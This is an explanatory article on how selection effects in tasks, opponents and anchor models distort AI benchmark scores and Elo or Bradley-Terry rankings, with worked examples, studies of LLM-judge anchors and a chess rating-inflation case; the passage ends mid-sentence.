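# How the choice of opponents and tasks distorts capability scores

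## What an evaluation score measures

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions in medicine or bugs in real software that the system has to fix. Other evaluations set two systems against each other, in a game or on the same request, and record which one wins. Developers and buyers usually see one number per system and use it to compare systems. These numbers can influence the direction of a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" to a 2012 result on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

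An evaluation score is an average over the tasks or opponents in the evaluation, so it can rise or fall when these change, even if the system stays the same. A selection effect is a change in a score or ranking caused by which tasks, opponents or results the evaluators included, not by the systems' skill.

### Scores and target populations

In the simplest benchmark, a system's score is the fraction of tasks it answers correctly. If the tasks fall into types, this score is the average of the system's scores on each type, weighted by that type's share of the tasks. The score therefore depends on the mix of types as well as on how well the system does on each one.

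Suppose model A scores 90% on coding tasks and 50% on legal tasks, while model B scores 70% on both. If coding makes up a share c of the benchmark and legal tasks make up the rest, A's score is 90c + 50(1 − c), or 50 + 40c. B's score is 70 whatever the mix. A leads only when c is greater than one half. With 80% coding, A leads 82 to 70, and with 20% coding, B leads 70 to 58.

Both averages are correct, and which one matters depends on the claim someone wants to make. A capability claim is about a target population, the full set of tasks or opponents that the claim covers. "A is better than B at coding" has a fairly clear target population, while "A is more capable than B" has none until the speaker specifies which tasks count and how much each one counts.

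Claims based on evaluation scores often go beyond what the tasks test. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Its creators described it as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where people read the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

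### What an evaluation leaves out

Most benchmarks contain only a part of their target population. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, divides the population into the tasks that a benchmark keeps and the tasks that it excludes. Write W for the excluded share. For two systems, and for any score that averages over tasks,

target difference = (1 − W) × difference on kept tasks + W × difference on excluded tasks.

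Suppose a benchmark keeps 400 of a population of 1,000 tasks, so the excluded share W is 0.6, and A leads B by 6 points on the kept tasks. If A trails by 2 points on the other 600, the target difference is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, and A still leads. If A trails by 5 points on them, the difference is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, and B is better on the full population. The two systems tie if A trails by 4 points. If the benchmark excluded only a tenth of the tasks, A would have to trail by 54 points on the excluded tasks to lose its lead.

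The identity is simple arithmetic, but its last term depends on how the two systems differ on the excluded tasks, which nobody knows until somebody runs both systems on them. Giving some of the kept tasks more weight does not help, because the excluded tasks still have a weight of zero.

The excluded share can be large. Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks, mostly for recommending products and predicting links in databases, and could compute W for seven. W ranged from 0.20 for a benchmark of citations between papers to 0.9997 for one of book recommendations, and six of the seven excluded more than half of their population. The unit differs between benchmarks (papers in one, pairs of users and items in another), so these figures describe each benchmark's coverage and do not rank the benchmarks by quality.

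Li also tested whether excluding candidates from a benchmark changes how models rank. The benchmark, WN18RR, is drawn from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and systems have to rank candidates for a missing link between two senses. Li restored the candidates that the benchmark leaves out, on average 63% of each list, and scored each model by the chance that it ranks the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057 on the kept candidates, but ConvE led by 0.0104 on the full lists. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded word senses to match the kept ones in their number of links, so it depends on which population of candidates the score is meant to represent.

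The identity holds only when whole tasks are missing. When a benchmark instead removes candidates within each task, as WN18RR does, the score Li used still splits into a kept part and an excluded part, with a correction for lists that lose unequal shares of their candidates. Other common scores, such as reciprocal rank (1 divided by the position of the right answer in the list), do not split at all. A system can have a higher average reciprocal rank than another system on the kept candidates and on the excluded ones, yet a lower average when the two lists are combined.

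### Win rates, ratings and item response theory

In head-to-head evaluations, the basic score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, with ties counting as half a win. A system with 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 70%. The win rate is an average over opponents, just as a benchmark score is an average over tasks.

Rating systems try to take account of who the opponents were. The best known comes from chess and bears the name of its inventor, Arpad Elo. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference d between two ratings gives the expected score of the player who is d points ahead:

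expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. After each game, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets the step size. With K = 32, a player who is 100 points ahead gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every player would change no prediction, and ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable.

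Rankings of chatbots often rest on the closely related Bradley-Terry model. Websites known as arenas show a user two answers from different systems and ask which is better, and the model turns many such votes into one strength per system. It assumes that the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the difference of the two strengths:

log(P / (1 − P)) = strength of A − strength of B.

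The Bradley-Terry curve is the same as the Elo curve, apart from a change of units. In practice, Elo ratings change after each game, while a Bradley-Terry fit finds the strengths that make all the recorded results together most probable. The fit also gives predictions for pairs that never met. If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1, and if B does equally well against C, the model puts A's odds against C at 9 to 1, a win rate of 90%. That prediction depends on the assumption that one number is enough to describe each system's strength.

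Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, treats a question much as the Bradley-Terry model treats an opponent. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The number a, called discrimination, sets how steep the curve is. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2. For multiple-choice questions, another term raises the bottom of the curve to the chance of guessing correctly. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers, so a system that took mostly hard questions isn't necessarily rated as weak.

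*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks, estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty in one fit. The resulting order of models broadly matches users' experience, with GPT-5 above the earlier o3. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable and probably too high, because few models do well on them yet and most of the data therefore lie on the flat part of the curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, also uses item response theory. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing, and its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

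### Selection effects and other sources of error

A score can mislead for reasons unrelated to selection, and those call for different remedies. In a pure selection effect, every result is correct, but the mix of opponents or tasks is wrong for the claim being made.

Sampling noise is the error in a score that comes from which questions happened to be chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger "super-population" of possible questions, and the score as an estimate of the system's average over all of them. If the questions are independent and marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score near 84% on the 164 questions of the coding benchmark HumanEval has a standard error of about 3 points, so its 95% interval extends almost 6 points to either side. On 5,000 questions,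 a score near 65% has a standard error of 0.7 points. Questions in the reading test DROP are not independent, because many share a passage, and Miller computed a standard error three times larger after accounting for this grouping.

Adding more questions reduces noise but does not reduce a selection effect. If the benchmark in the earlier example draws 80% of its questions from coding, A's score converges on 82% as the benchmark grows, but the right figure for a user whose work is half coding and half law is 70%.

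Grading errors make individual results wrong. Sometimes the answer key is at fault. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the theory to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest. Often the key is correct but the automatic grader fails. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), human inspectors judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid. Grading problems accounted for more than nine in ten of these, and wrong keys for only about 3%.

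Such errors can be common enough to cap scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Some of their tests reject correct work and others accept incomplete work, so the net effect can be to raise or lower a score.

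Badly written questions can also change a ranking. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares ten language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing such questions. Models moved by up to two places. Removing the same number of questions at random moved them less.

A model's score depends partly on the instructions in its prompt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its prompt tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that line, a model might reorganise the code sensibly and still fail, because the grader runs the original tests. Two laboratories that use different prompts can therefore publish different scores for the same model on identical tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this variation by taking a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings.

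Contamination means that test items, or close copies, were in the system's training data. The system may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, in which case its score does not carry over to new questions of the same kind. From the outside, contamination can look exactly like selection. For example, it could cause a model to score higher on the 2024 problems from AIME, an annual American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, than on the 2025 ones. The natural explanation for that gap, however, would be that 2024 was an easier year and that choosing it raised the model's score.

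Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested that explanation against human results. If contestants at a given rank solved 60% of the problems in 2025 and 65% in 2024, for example, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should score about 65% on the 2024 problems. Many models scored higher on the 2024 problems than the human results predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40%. An easier year cannot explain that excess, assuming that difficulty changes in the same way for people and models. The same comparison on HMMT, a less well-known competition whose problems are less likely to be in training data, left a much smaller gap, which lends that assumption some support. Contamination is the better explanation for AIME 2024, and avoiding it would require new problems rather than a different mix of old ones.

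### What "underlying skill" can mean

Selection effects are defined by contrast with skill, a word that has two meanings in this literature. In the first, skill is a system's expected performance on a named population of tasks, meaning the average score it would reach if it attempted all of them. Miller's "true" mean score is an example. Skill in this sense depends on the population, so Model A has a skill of 90% on coding but 70% on an even mix of coding and law.

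A claim based on a benchmark score has to name the population of questions it covers. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011), a paper on judging research by citation counts, objects that the idea of a super-population is circular, because it is defined as whatever population the data would represent if they were a random sample. The same objection applies to benchmarks. Miller's formula gives a correct margin of error for the population the questions in effect came from, but it doesn't show whether that is the population in the claim.

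In the second meaning, skill is a latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that statisticians infer from results on many tasks. The θ of item response theory is the standard example. Its attraction is that, if the model fits, an easy test and a hard test lead to the same ability. The price is a strong assumption. With a single θ, the abler system has the better chance on every question. Models A and B break this rule, since A is better at coding and B at law. A single-ability fit would still rank them, and the order would depend on how many questions of each type were in the data. Inferring a latent ability corrects for differences in difficulty and does not by itself remove selection effects. (Whether AI systems have one general ability at all is a separate dispute.)

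### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Under either meaning, a benchmark's makers must say what they are measuring and choose tasks accordingly. Psychologists call the result construct validity, which is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

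Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often because the term being defined, such as "harmlessness", can mean many things. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% used only convenience sampling, meaning that the makers took what was readily available, and another 27.0% used it in part. Convenience sampling can introduce a bias that is easy to miss. For example, AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a good score is weak evidence about problems with large numbers. More than half of the benchmarks (55.2%) used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning that the makers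 defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked items from it. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random, including 7.0% that drew all of them that way.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers separately coded 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference. Even so, most of the benchmarks did not use random sampling, which limits the usefulness of error bars and statistical tests because the usual formulas assume it. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

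## How the strength of the opponents changes win rates and ratings

Suppose for now that skill is a single number and that the Elo formula gives the exact chances. A player rated 1500 has an expected score of 76% against opponents rated 1300 and 24% against opponents rated 1700. If a share w of the opponents are rated 1300 and the rest are rated 1700, the player's win rate is 24 + 52w percent. An organiser could produce any win rate from 24% to 76% by choosing the mix of opponents.

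The choice of opponents can also reverse a ranking by win rate. A player rated 1600 who meets only 1700s has an expected score of 36%, while a 1500 player who meets only 1300s has one of 76%. Publishing the opponents' average rating next to the win rate helps, but it isn't enough, because expected score in the Elo system is not a linear function of the rating difference. If half the opponents are rated 900 and half 1700, their average is still 1300, but the 1500 player's expected score falls to 60%.

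### How ratings correct for opponents

In the Elo system, the points a player gains for a win or loses for a defeat depend on the opponent's rating. With K = 32, a player rated 1500 gains 7.7 points for beating a 1300-rated opponent and loses 24.3 for a defeat, so 76 wins in 100 games leave the rating about where it was. Against 1700-rated opponents the two amounts swap, and 24 wins in 100 are enough to keep the rating steady. The rating stays near 1500 in both cases, although the win rates are 52 percentage points apart. A Bradley-Terry fit also adjusts for the strength of the opponents, but in one step, by finding the strengths at which each player's total score equals the total the model predicts against the opponents that player met.

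This correction needs results that connect all the players, since ratings from separate pools are not comparable. A few games between two pools may not be enough to link them, because if one pool wins them all, the best-fitting rating gap is infinite. The fitted ratings are finite only if, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten or drawn with someone in the other.

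Sometimes a single player connects separate sets of ratings. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool for comparing language models that includes votes from several arenas. Only one model appears in all of them, and the tool uses it to put the ratings on a common scale. Any error in that model's rating within one arena therefore shifts every other model's rating there by the same amount. A conversion formula can also connect two rating systems. In 2024, US Chess, the American federation, adopted a formula for converting ratings from FIDE, the international federation, but it contained an error. The corrected version typically gave ratings about 200 points lower.

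The correction also works only if differences in strength add up. In the earlier example, where A wins 75% against B and B wins 75% against C, the predicted 90% for A against C corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points. If A actually scores only 80% against C, that result corresponds to a lead of 241 points. A's lead over C is then 241 points when calculated from its games against C, but 382 when calculated from its games against B. A's rating therefore depends on the schedule, and the correction no longer removes the effect of the opponents. In the extreme case, the results are intransitive, with C beating A even though A beats B and B beats C.

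### A closed pool: the rating of Claude Bloodgood

Claude Bloodgood was a chess player serving a life sentence for murder in Virginia. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* lists his ratings from 1960 to 1978 as between about 1800 and 2100. By the end of 1996 his rating was 2712, high enough to qualify for the US Championship. In the five years from early 1994 he played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments, mostly against other inmates.

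Some of these tournaments admitted outsiders. Virginia players who had met Bloodgood told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700 than a 2700. This is hearsay, without a list of results, but the two levels are hard to confuse because a 1700 player has an expected score of 0.3% against a true 2700.

In the basic Elo system the winner gains the points the loser loses, so the average rating in a closed pool cannot rise. Extra points can come from newcomers, because a beginner whose first rating is too high loses the surplus to whoever wins the next games. They can also come from a rating floor, a level below which a player's rating cannot fall, because a player at the floor loses nothing in defeat but the winner still gains points. The US Chess Federation's *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996), which do not name Bloodgood, record growing abuse through private tournaments in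 which players at their floors served as "sources of rating points".

Grinberg thinks Bloodgood, a former rating statistician for the state federation, probably manipulated the system. Bloodgood denied wrongdoing and blamed the way the federation ran its ratings. Some of the rise could have happened without cheating, because a player who wins every game keeps gaining points. With K = 32, a player who starts 700 points above opponents whose ratings stay fixed gains almost 50 points from 100 straight wins. The prison ratings may have predicted prison games well, but inmates played too few games against outsiders for the ratings to be comparable with anyone else's.

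Lieberman (1996) reports in *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* that the federation's delegates responded in August 1996 by barring prison members' ratings from "Top 50" lists and from use in invitations. The meeting's agenda (USCF, 1996) also proposed that once a prison member became a regular member, their rating be treated as if it were based on one game, so that results against the wider membership would quickly outweigh it. The federation's Ratings Committee later revised the formulas for new players so that a game between two unrated players starts from ratings estimated from their ages.

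### Comparing every model with one anchor

Developers often replace human voters with a judge, a language model that reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Two popular benchmarks of this kind, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare every model with a fixed reference model called the anchor. By default, AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and uses a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor, according to Lushtaku and colleagues. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts and uses one anchor per category, OpenAI's o3-mini for hard questions and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

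When all models face the same anchor, none benefits from weaker opponents, and adding a new model leaves the existing win rates unchanged. An anchor also requires fewer judgements. Comparing 22 models with an outside anchor on 750 prompts takes 16,500 judgements, while a full round robin, in which every model meets every other, takes 173,250. Adding a 23rd model takes another 750 judgements with an anchor and 16,500 in a round robin. The total grows in proportion to the number of models with an anchor, and roughly with the square of that number in a round robin.

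If skill is a single number, the stronger of two models has the better chance against every opponent, so any anchor ranks them correctly given enough prompts. But with a limited number of prompts, the anchor's strength matters. Two models rated 1550 and 1600 have expected win rates of 57% and 64% against an anchor rated 1500. On 750 prompts, that gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, if the two win rates are independent. Against an anchor rated 2100, the expected win rates are 4.0% and 5.3%, and the gap is only 1.2 times its standard error.

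### A test of 22 anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of anchor, the model that all others are compared against, affects model rankings. They had five judge models compare the answers of every pair of 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they ranked the models by a Bradley-Terry fit to all of that judge's comparisons. They then used each of the 22 models as the only anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

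Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Its last column shows the share of informative comparisons, which are those that helped tell two models apart.

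| Anchor | Agreement with round robin | Agreement with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 0.948 | 0.495 | 59.6% |
| o1 | 0.948 | 0.476 | 60.1% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.939 | 0.467 | 57.2% |
| Athene V2 Chat | 0.922 | 0.429 | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 0.486 | 56.2% |
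| o3 Mini High | 0.913 | 0.476 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.5 (Preview) | 0.913 | 0.495 | 61.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.913 | 0.533 | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 0.457 | 59.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.905 | 0.543 | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.905 | 0.505 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| o4 Mini | 0.896 | 0.448 | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.879 | 0.486 | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct | 0.870 | 0.476 | 53.3% |
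| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.870 | 0.381 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.861 | 0.476 | 53.5% |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick Instruct | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The 22 models form 231 pairs. Using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor reversed the round-robin order of 5 pairs, and using o3 reversed 21. The worst anchor, o3, was the strongest model in the set, and the next worst, Llama 4 Maverick, was among the weakest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted agreement against the anchor's own rank and found an inverted U, with the best anchors in the middle.

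All five judges gave the same result for o3. It was the worst anchor under every one of them, by both measures.

| Judge | Best anchor vs round robin | o3 vs round robin | Best anchor vs humans | o3 vs humans | Round robin vs humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 | 0.419 |
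| Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

Changing the anchor shifted agreement with the human ranking by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. Changing the judge while keeping the full round robin shifted it by 0.18, from 0.333 to 0.514. Developers therefore have as much reason to choose the anchor carefully as they do the judge.

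The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick did better than the average anchor when either GPT-OSS model was the judge, though judges also differ on which models are weak. A smaller test on AlpacaEval, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge, supports the pattern that both weak and strong anchors do worse than mid-range ones. Falcon 40B Instruct, much older and weaker than most of the other models, was the worst anchor, at 0.600. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was second worst, at 0.782, and the mid-range Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were best, at 0.964.

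Differences among the middling anchors deserve little weight. The anchor that best matched the human ranking changed from judge to judge, and it always beat the full round robin, even though the round robin uses far more data. The highest of 22 scores is probably partly due to luck. The human ranking is also an imperfect standard, because Chatbot Arena's voters did not judge the same 750 sets of answers.

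### Informative comparisons and the number of prompts

Comparing two models through an anchor gives only indirect evidence. If the judge prefers the anchor's answer to both models' answers on a prompt, that prompt provides no evidence about which model is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor, and they calculate the share of all prompt-pair combinations that are informative.

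An anchor of middling strength is best because it separates the most pairs of rivals, meaning pairs in which one model beats the anchor and the other loses to it. If k of the anchor's 21 rivals beat it on a prompt, with no ties, the prompt separates k(21 − k) of the 210 pairs. That is 110 pairs (52%) if 10 rivals beat the anchor, 38 pairs (18%) if 2 do, and no pairs if none do. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

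The measured shares, 45% for o3 and 61% for o3 Mini, are higher than this count suggests because the judges also distinguished clear wins from slight ones. A clear loss and a slight loss to o3 therefore count as different verdicts. The anchor rankings did not use these margins, so the 500 prompts on which o3 beat every other model did not help rank the others.

Across the 22 anchors, the informative share accounts for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the round robin. It is more useful for identifying bad anchors than for ranking good ones. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini had a higher share than Gemma 3 27B but agreed less with the full ranking.

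A benchmark needs more prompts in total when a smaller share of them is informative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many are needed for a sign test, which counts the prompts on which one model did better than the other and ignores ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at a one-sided significance level of 5%. If the better model wins 55% of the informative prompts, the test needs 617 of them. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. If the better model wins 60%, the totals drop to 251 and 341, so the benchmark is large enough to detect a difference of that size with either anchor.

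A test that uses the margins, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight, needs fewer prompts. In simulations of the 55% case with an average anchor, it needed 930 instead of 1,143, which is still more than Arena-Hard contains.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, adding prompts raised the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking nearly to the round robin's level by about 600 prompts, but o3's agreement was still far lower at 750. Noise may explain this, since using o3 as the anchor left few informative prompts. Intransitive preferences in the judge could also cause it, and more prompts would not remove those.

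### Choosing an anchor, or doing without one

Some evaluations don't need an outside anchor. For three models, comparing all pairs takes three judgements per prompt, the same number as comparing each with a fourth model. To test whether a new method improves on an old one, evaluators can compare the two directly, though the result doesn't support claims about other pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor only for ranking four or more models, and advise picking one from the middle of the group and publishing its informative share. A small pilot is enough to find a suitable anchor. With 10 prompts and at least three models, the estimated informative shares correlated at 0.86 or more with those from the full benchmark.

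The best anchor changes as models improve. For these 22 models, the most informative anchor was o3 Mini, Arena-Hard's default for hard questions. Against much stronger models, o3 Mini would lose almost every comparison, and the benchmark would again fail to tell those models apart.

Newer tools spread the comparisons over many opponents. To rate a new model, JudgeArena draws battles from a public arena, has a judge compare the new model's answers with those of the arena's models, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to these verdicts together with the existing human votes. Lushtaku and colleagues used 1,000 judged battles per model, so the cost still grows only in proportion to the number of models. (Other methods choose opponents of similar strength as the evaluation proceeds.)

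JudgeArena also accounts for how much better one answer is than the other. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the tool converts the difference d into a probability of winning, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3d)). Scores of 10 and 9 give the better answer a 57% chance of winning, and scores of 10 and 1 give it a 94% chance. Fitting the ratings to these probabilities instead of to wins and losses brought them closer to the ratings from human votes.

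In a test on 20 models and 2,000 battles, the judge's ratings differed from the human ones by 54 Elo points on average. A gap that size means an expected score of 58%, so the method cannot reliably order models that are close together. It can still separate models that score almost the same against a strong anchor. The small models Tiny-Aya-Global and EuroLLM-9B won 2% and 1% of their comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0, with overlapping 95% intervals. The method rated them 600 and 499, with intervals that did not overlap. The 101-point difference implies that Tiny-Aya-Global would score about 64% against EuroLLM-9B.

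## When results between opponents form a cycle

When A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, the results are transitive if A also tends to beat C and intransitive if C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings cannot represent such a cycle, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Results can form a cycle even when the models have a consistent ranking on each type of task. Suppose an evaluation's prompts are split equally among coding, law and fiction. Three models rank A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on law and C, A, B on fiction. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. If coding instead makes up 60% of the prompts and law and fiction 20% each, A beats B on 80% of the prompts and C on 60%, so the cycle disappears. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model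 preferences* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single model's preferences, which can look circular when repeated answers mix several consistent orderings.

### Degrees of transitivity

The absence of cycles is only the weakest form of transitivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three standard forms. Suppose A wins at least half of its games against B, and B wins at least half against C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to win at least half against C. The moderate form requires A's win rate against C to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates, and the strong form requires it to be at least the larger.

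Only the strong form of transitivity makes the choice of anchor harmless. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 65%, there is no cycle and A is the best of the three. But with C as the anchor, B scores 70% and A only 65%, so B ranks first. A benchmark with a fixed anchor can therefore give the wrong order even when the results contain no cycle.

Even strong transitivity does not guarantee that one rating per player can reproduce all the win rates. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition. For every three players, the log-odds around the triangle must sum to zero:

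log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0,

where p_AB is A's chance of beating B. Ratings always satisfy this, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) is zero. Conversely, if every triangle sums to zero, one can set one player's rating to zero and give each other player its log-odds against that player, and the resulting differences match every pairing.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that results that violate Elo's assumptions can reverse a ranking even when they are transitive. In their example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with the same probability, and player 2 beats player 3 with a different probability. If player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, player 1's average win rate is 55% and player 2's is 70%. With equal numbers of games per pairing, a Bradley-Terry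 fit ranks player 2 first, although player 1 beats both opponents more often than not. Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on what it is used to claim, since player 2 does have the higher average win rate in this field.

### Splitting a results table into two parts

The Hodge decomposition, a result borrowed from geometry, splits any complete table of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write M_ij for the log-odds that player i beats player j. With n players, each player's rating is the average of that player's row, counting zero for the player against itself:

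r_i = (1/n) × (sum of M_ij over all players j).

The transitive part of each entry is r_i − r_j, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60%. In Elo points, which are rescaled log-odds, these win rates correspond to leads of about 190, 190 and 70. A's rating is (190 − 70)/3 = 40, B's is (−190 + 190)/3 = 0 and C's is (70 − 190)/3 = −40.

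| Pairing | Observed lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 190 | 40 | 150 |
| B over C | 190 | 40 | 150 |
| C over A | 70 | −80 | 150 |

The cyclic part is the same size for all three pairs and equals a third of the triangle's sum. It cancels out for each player. For example, A gains 150 points against B and loses 150 against C. The ratings therefore leave it out and place A 80 points above C, although C wins 60% of their games.

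The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. Here the cyclic part accounts for 67,500 of 77,100, or 88%. If A instead beat C 80% of the time, a lead of about 240 points, the cyclic part would be 47 points per pairing and account for 5% of the sum of squares.

A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of games gives slightly different ratings from these, because it matches average win rates rather than average log-odds. In the example, it puts A about 35 points above B instead of 40. Okahara and colleagues point out that for win-loss data the fit may not recover the transitive part, even when the schedule is complete and balanced.

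### How the schedule can decide the ranking

The cyclic part cancels only if each player meets the others equally often. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give the example of three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. In a balanced tournament, a Bradley-Terry fit rates them equally and predicts even odds in every game, although the winner is always certain. If rock and scissors then play extra games against each other, the fit ranks rock first.

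Suppose rock plays scissors 80 times, and each of the other pairs plays 10 times. Rock wins 80 of its 90 games, paper 10 of 20, and scissors 10 of 90. The best-fitting ratings are about +196 for rock, 0 for paper and −196 for scissors. These ratings imply that rock has a 76% chance of beating paper, although it always loses to paper. If paper and rock played 80 times instead, and the other pairs 10 times each, paper would come first by the same margin. An organiser who controls the pairings can therefore choose the winner. The Bradley-Terry adjustment for opponents does not prevent this, because it assumes additivity, which these results violate.

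Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that this problem is general. Whenever the log-odds do not sum to zero around every triangle, at least two schedules lead to different final Elo ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players, so that the rating gap between them is the sum of the leads along the chain. Applied to the cycle in the table, it gives a different leader for each missing pairing:

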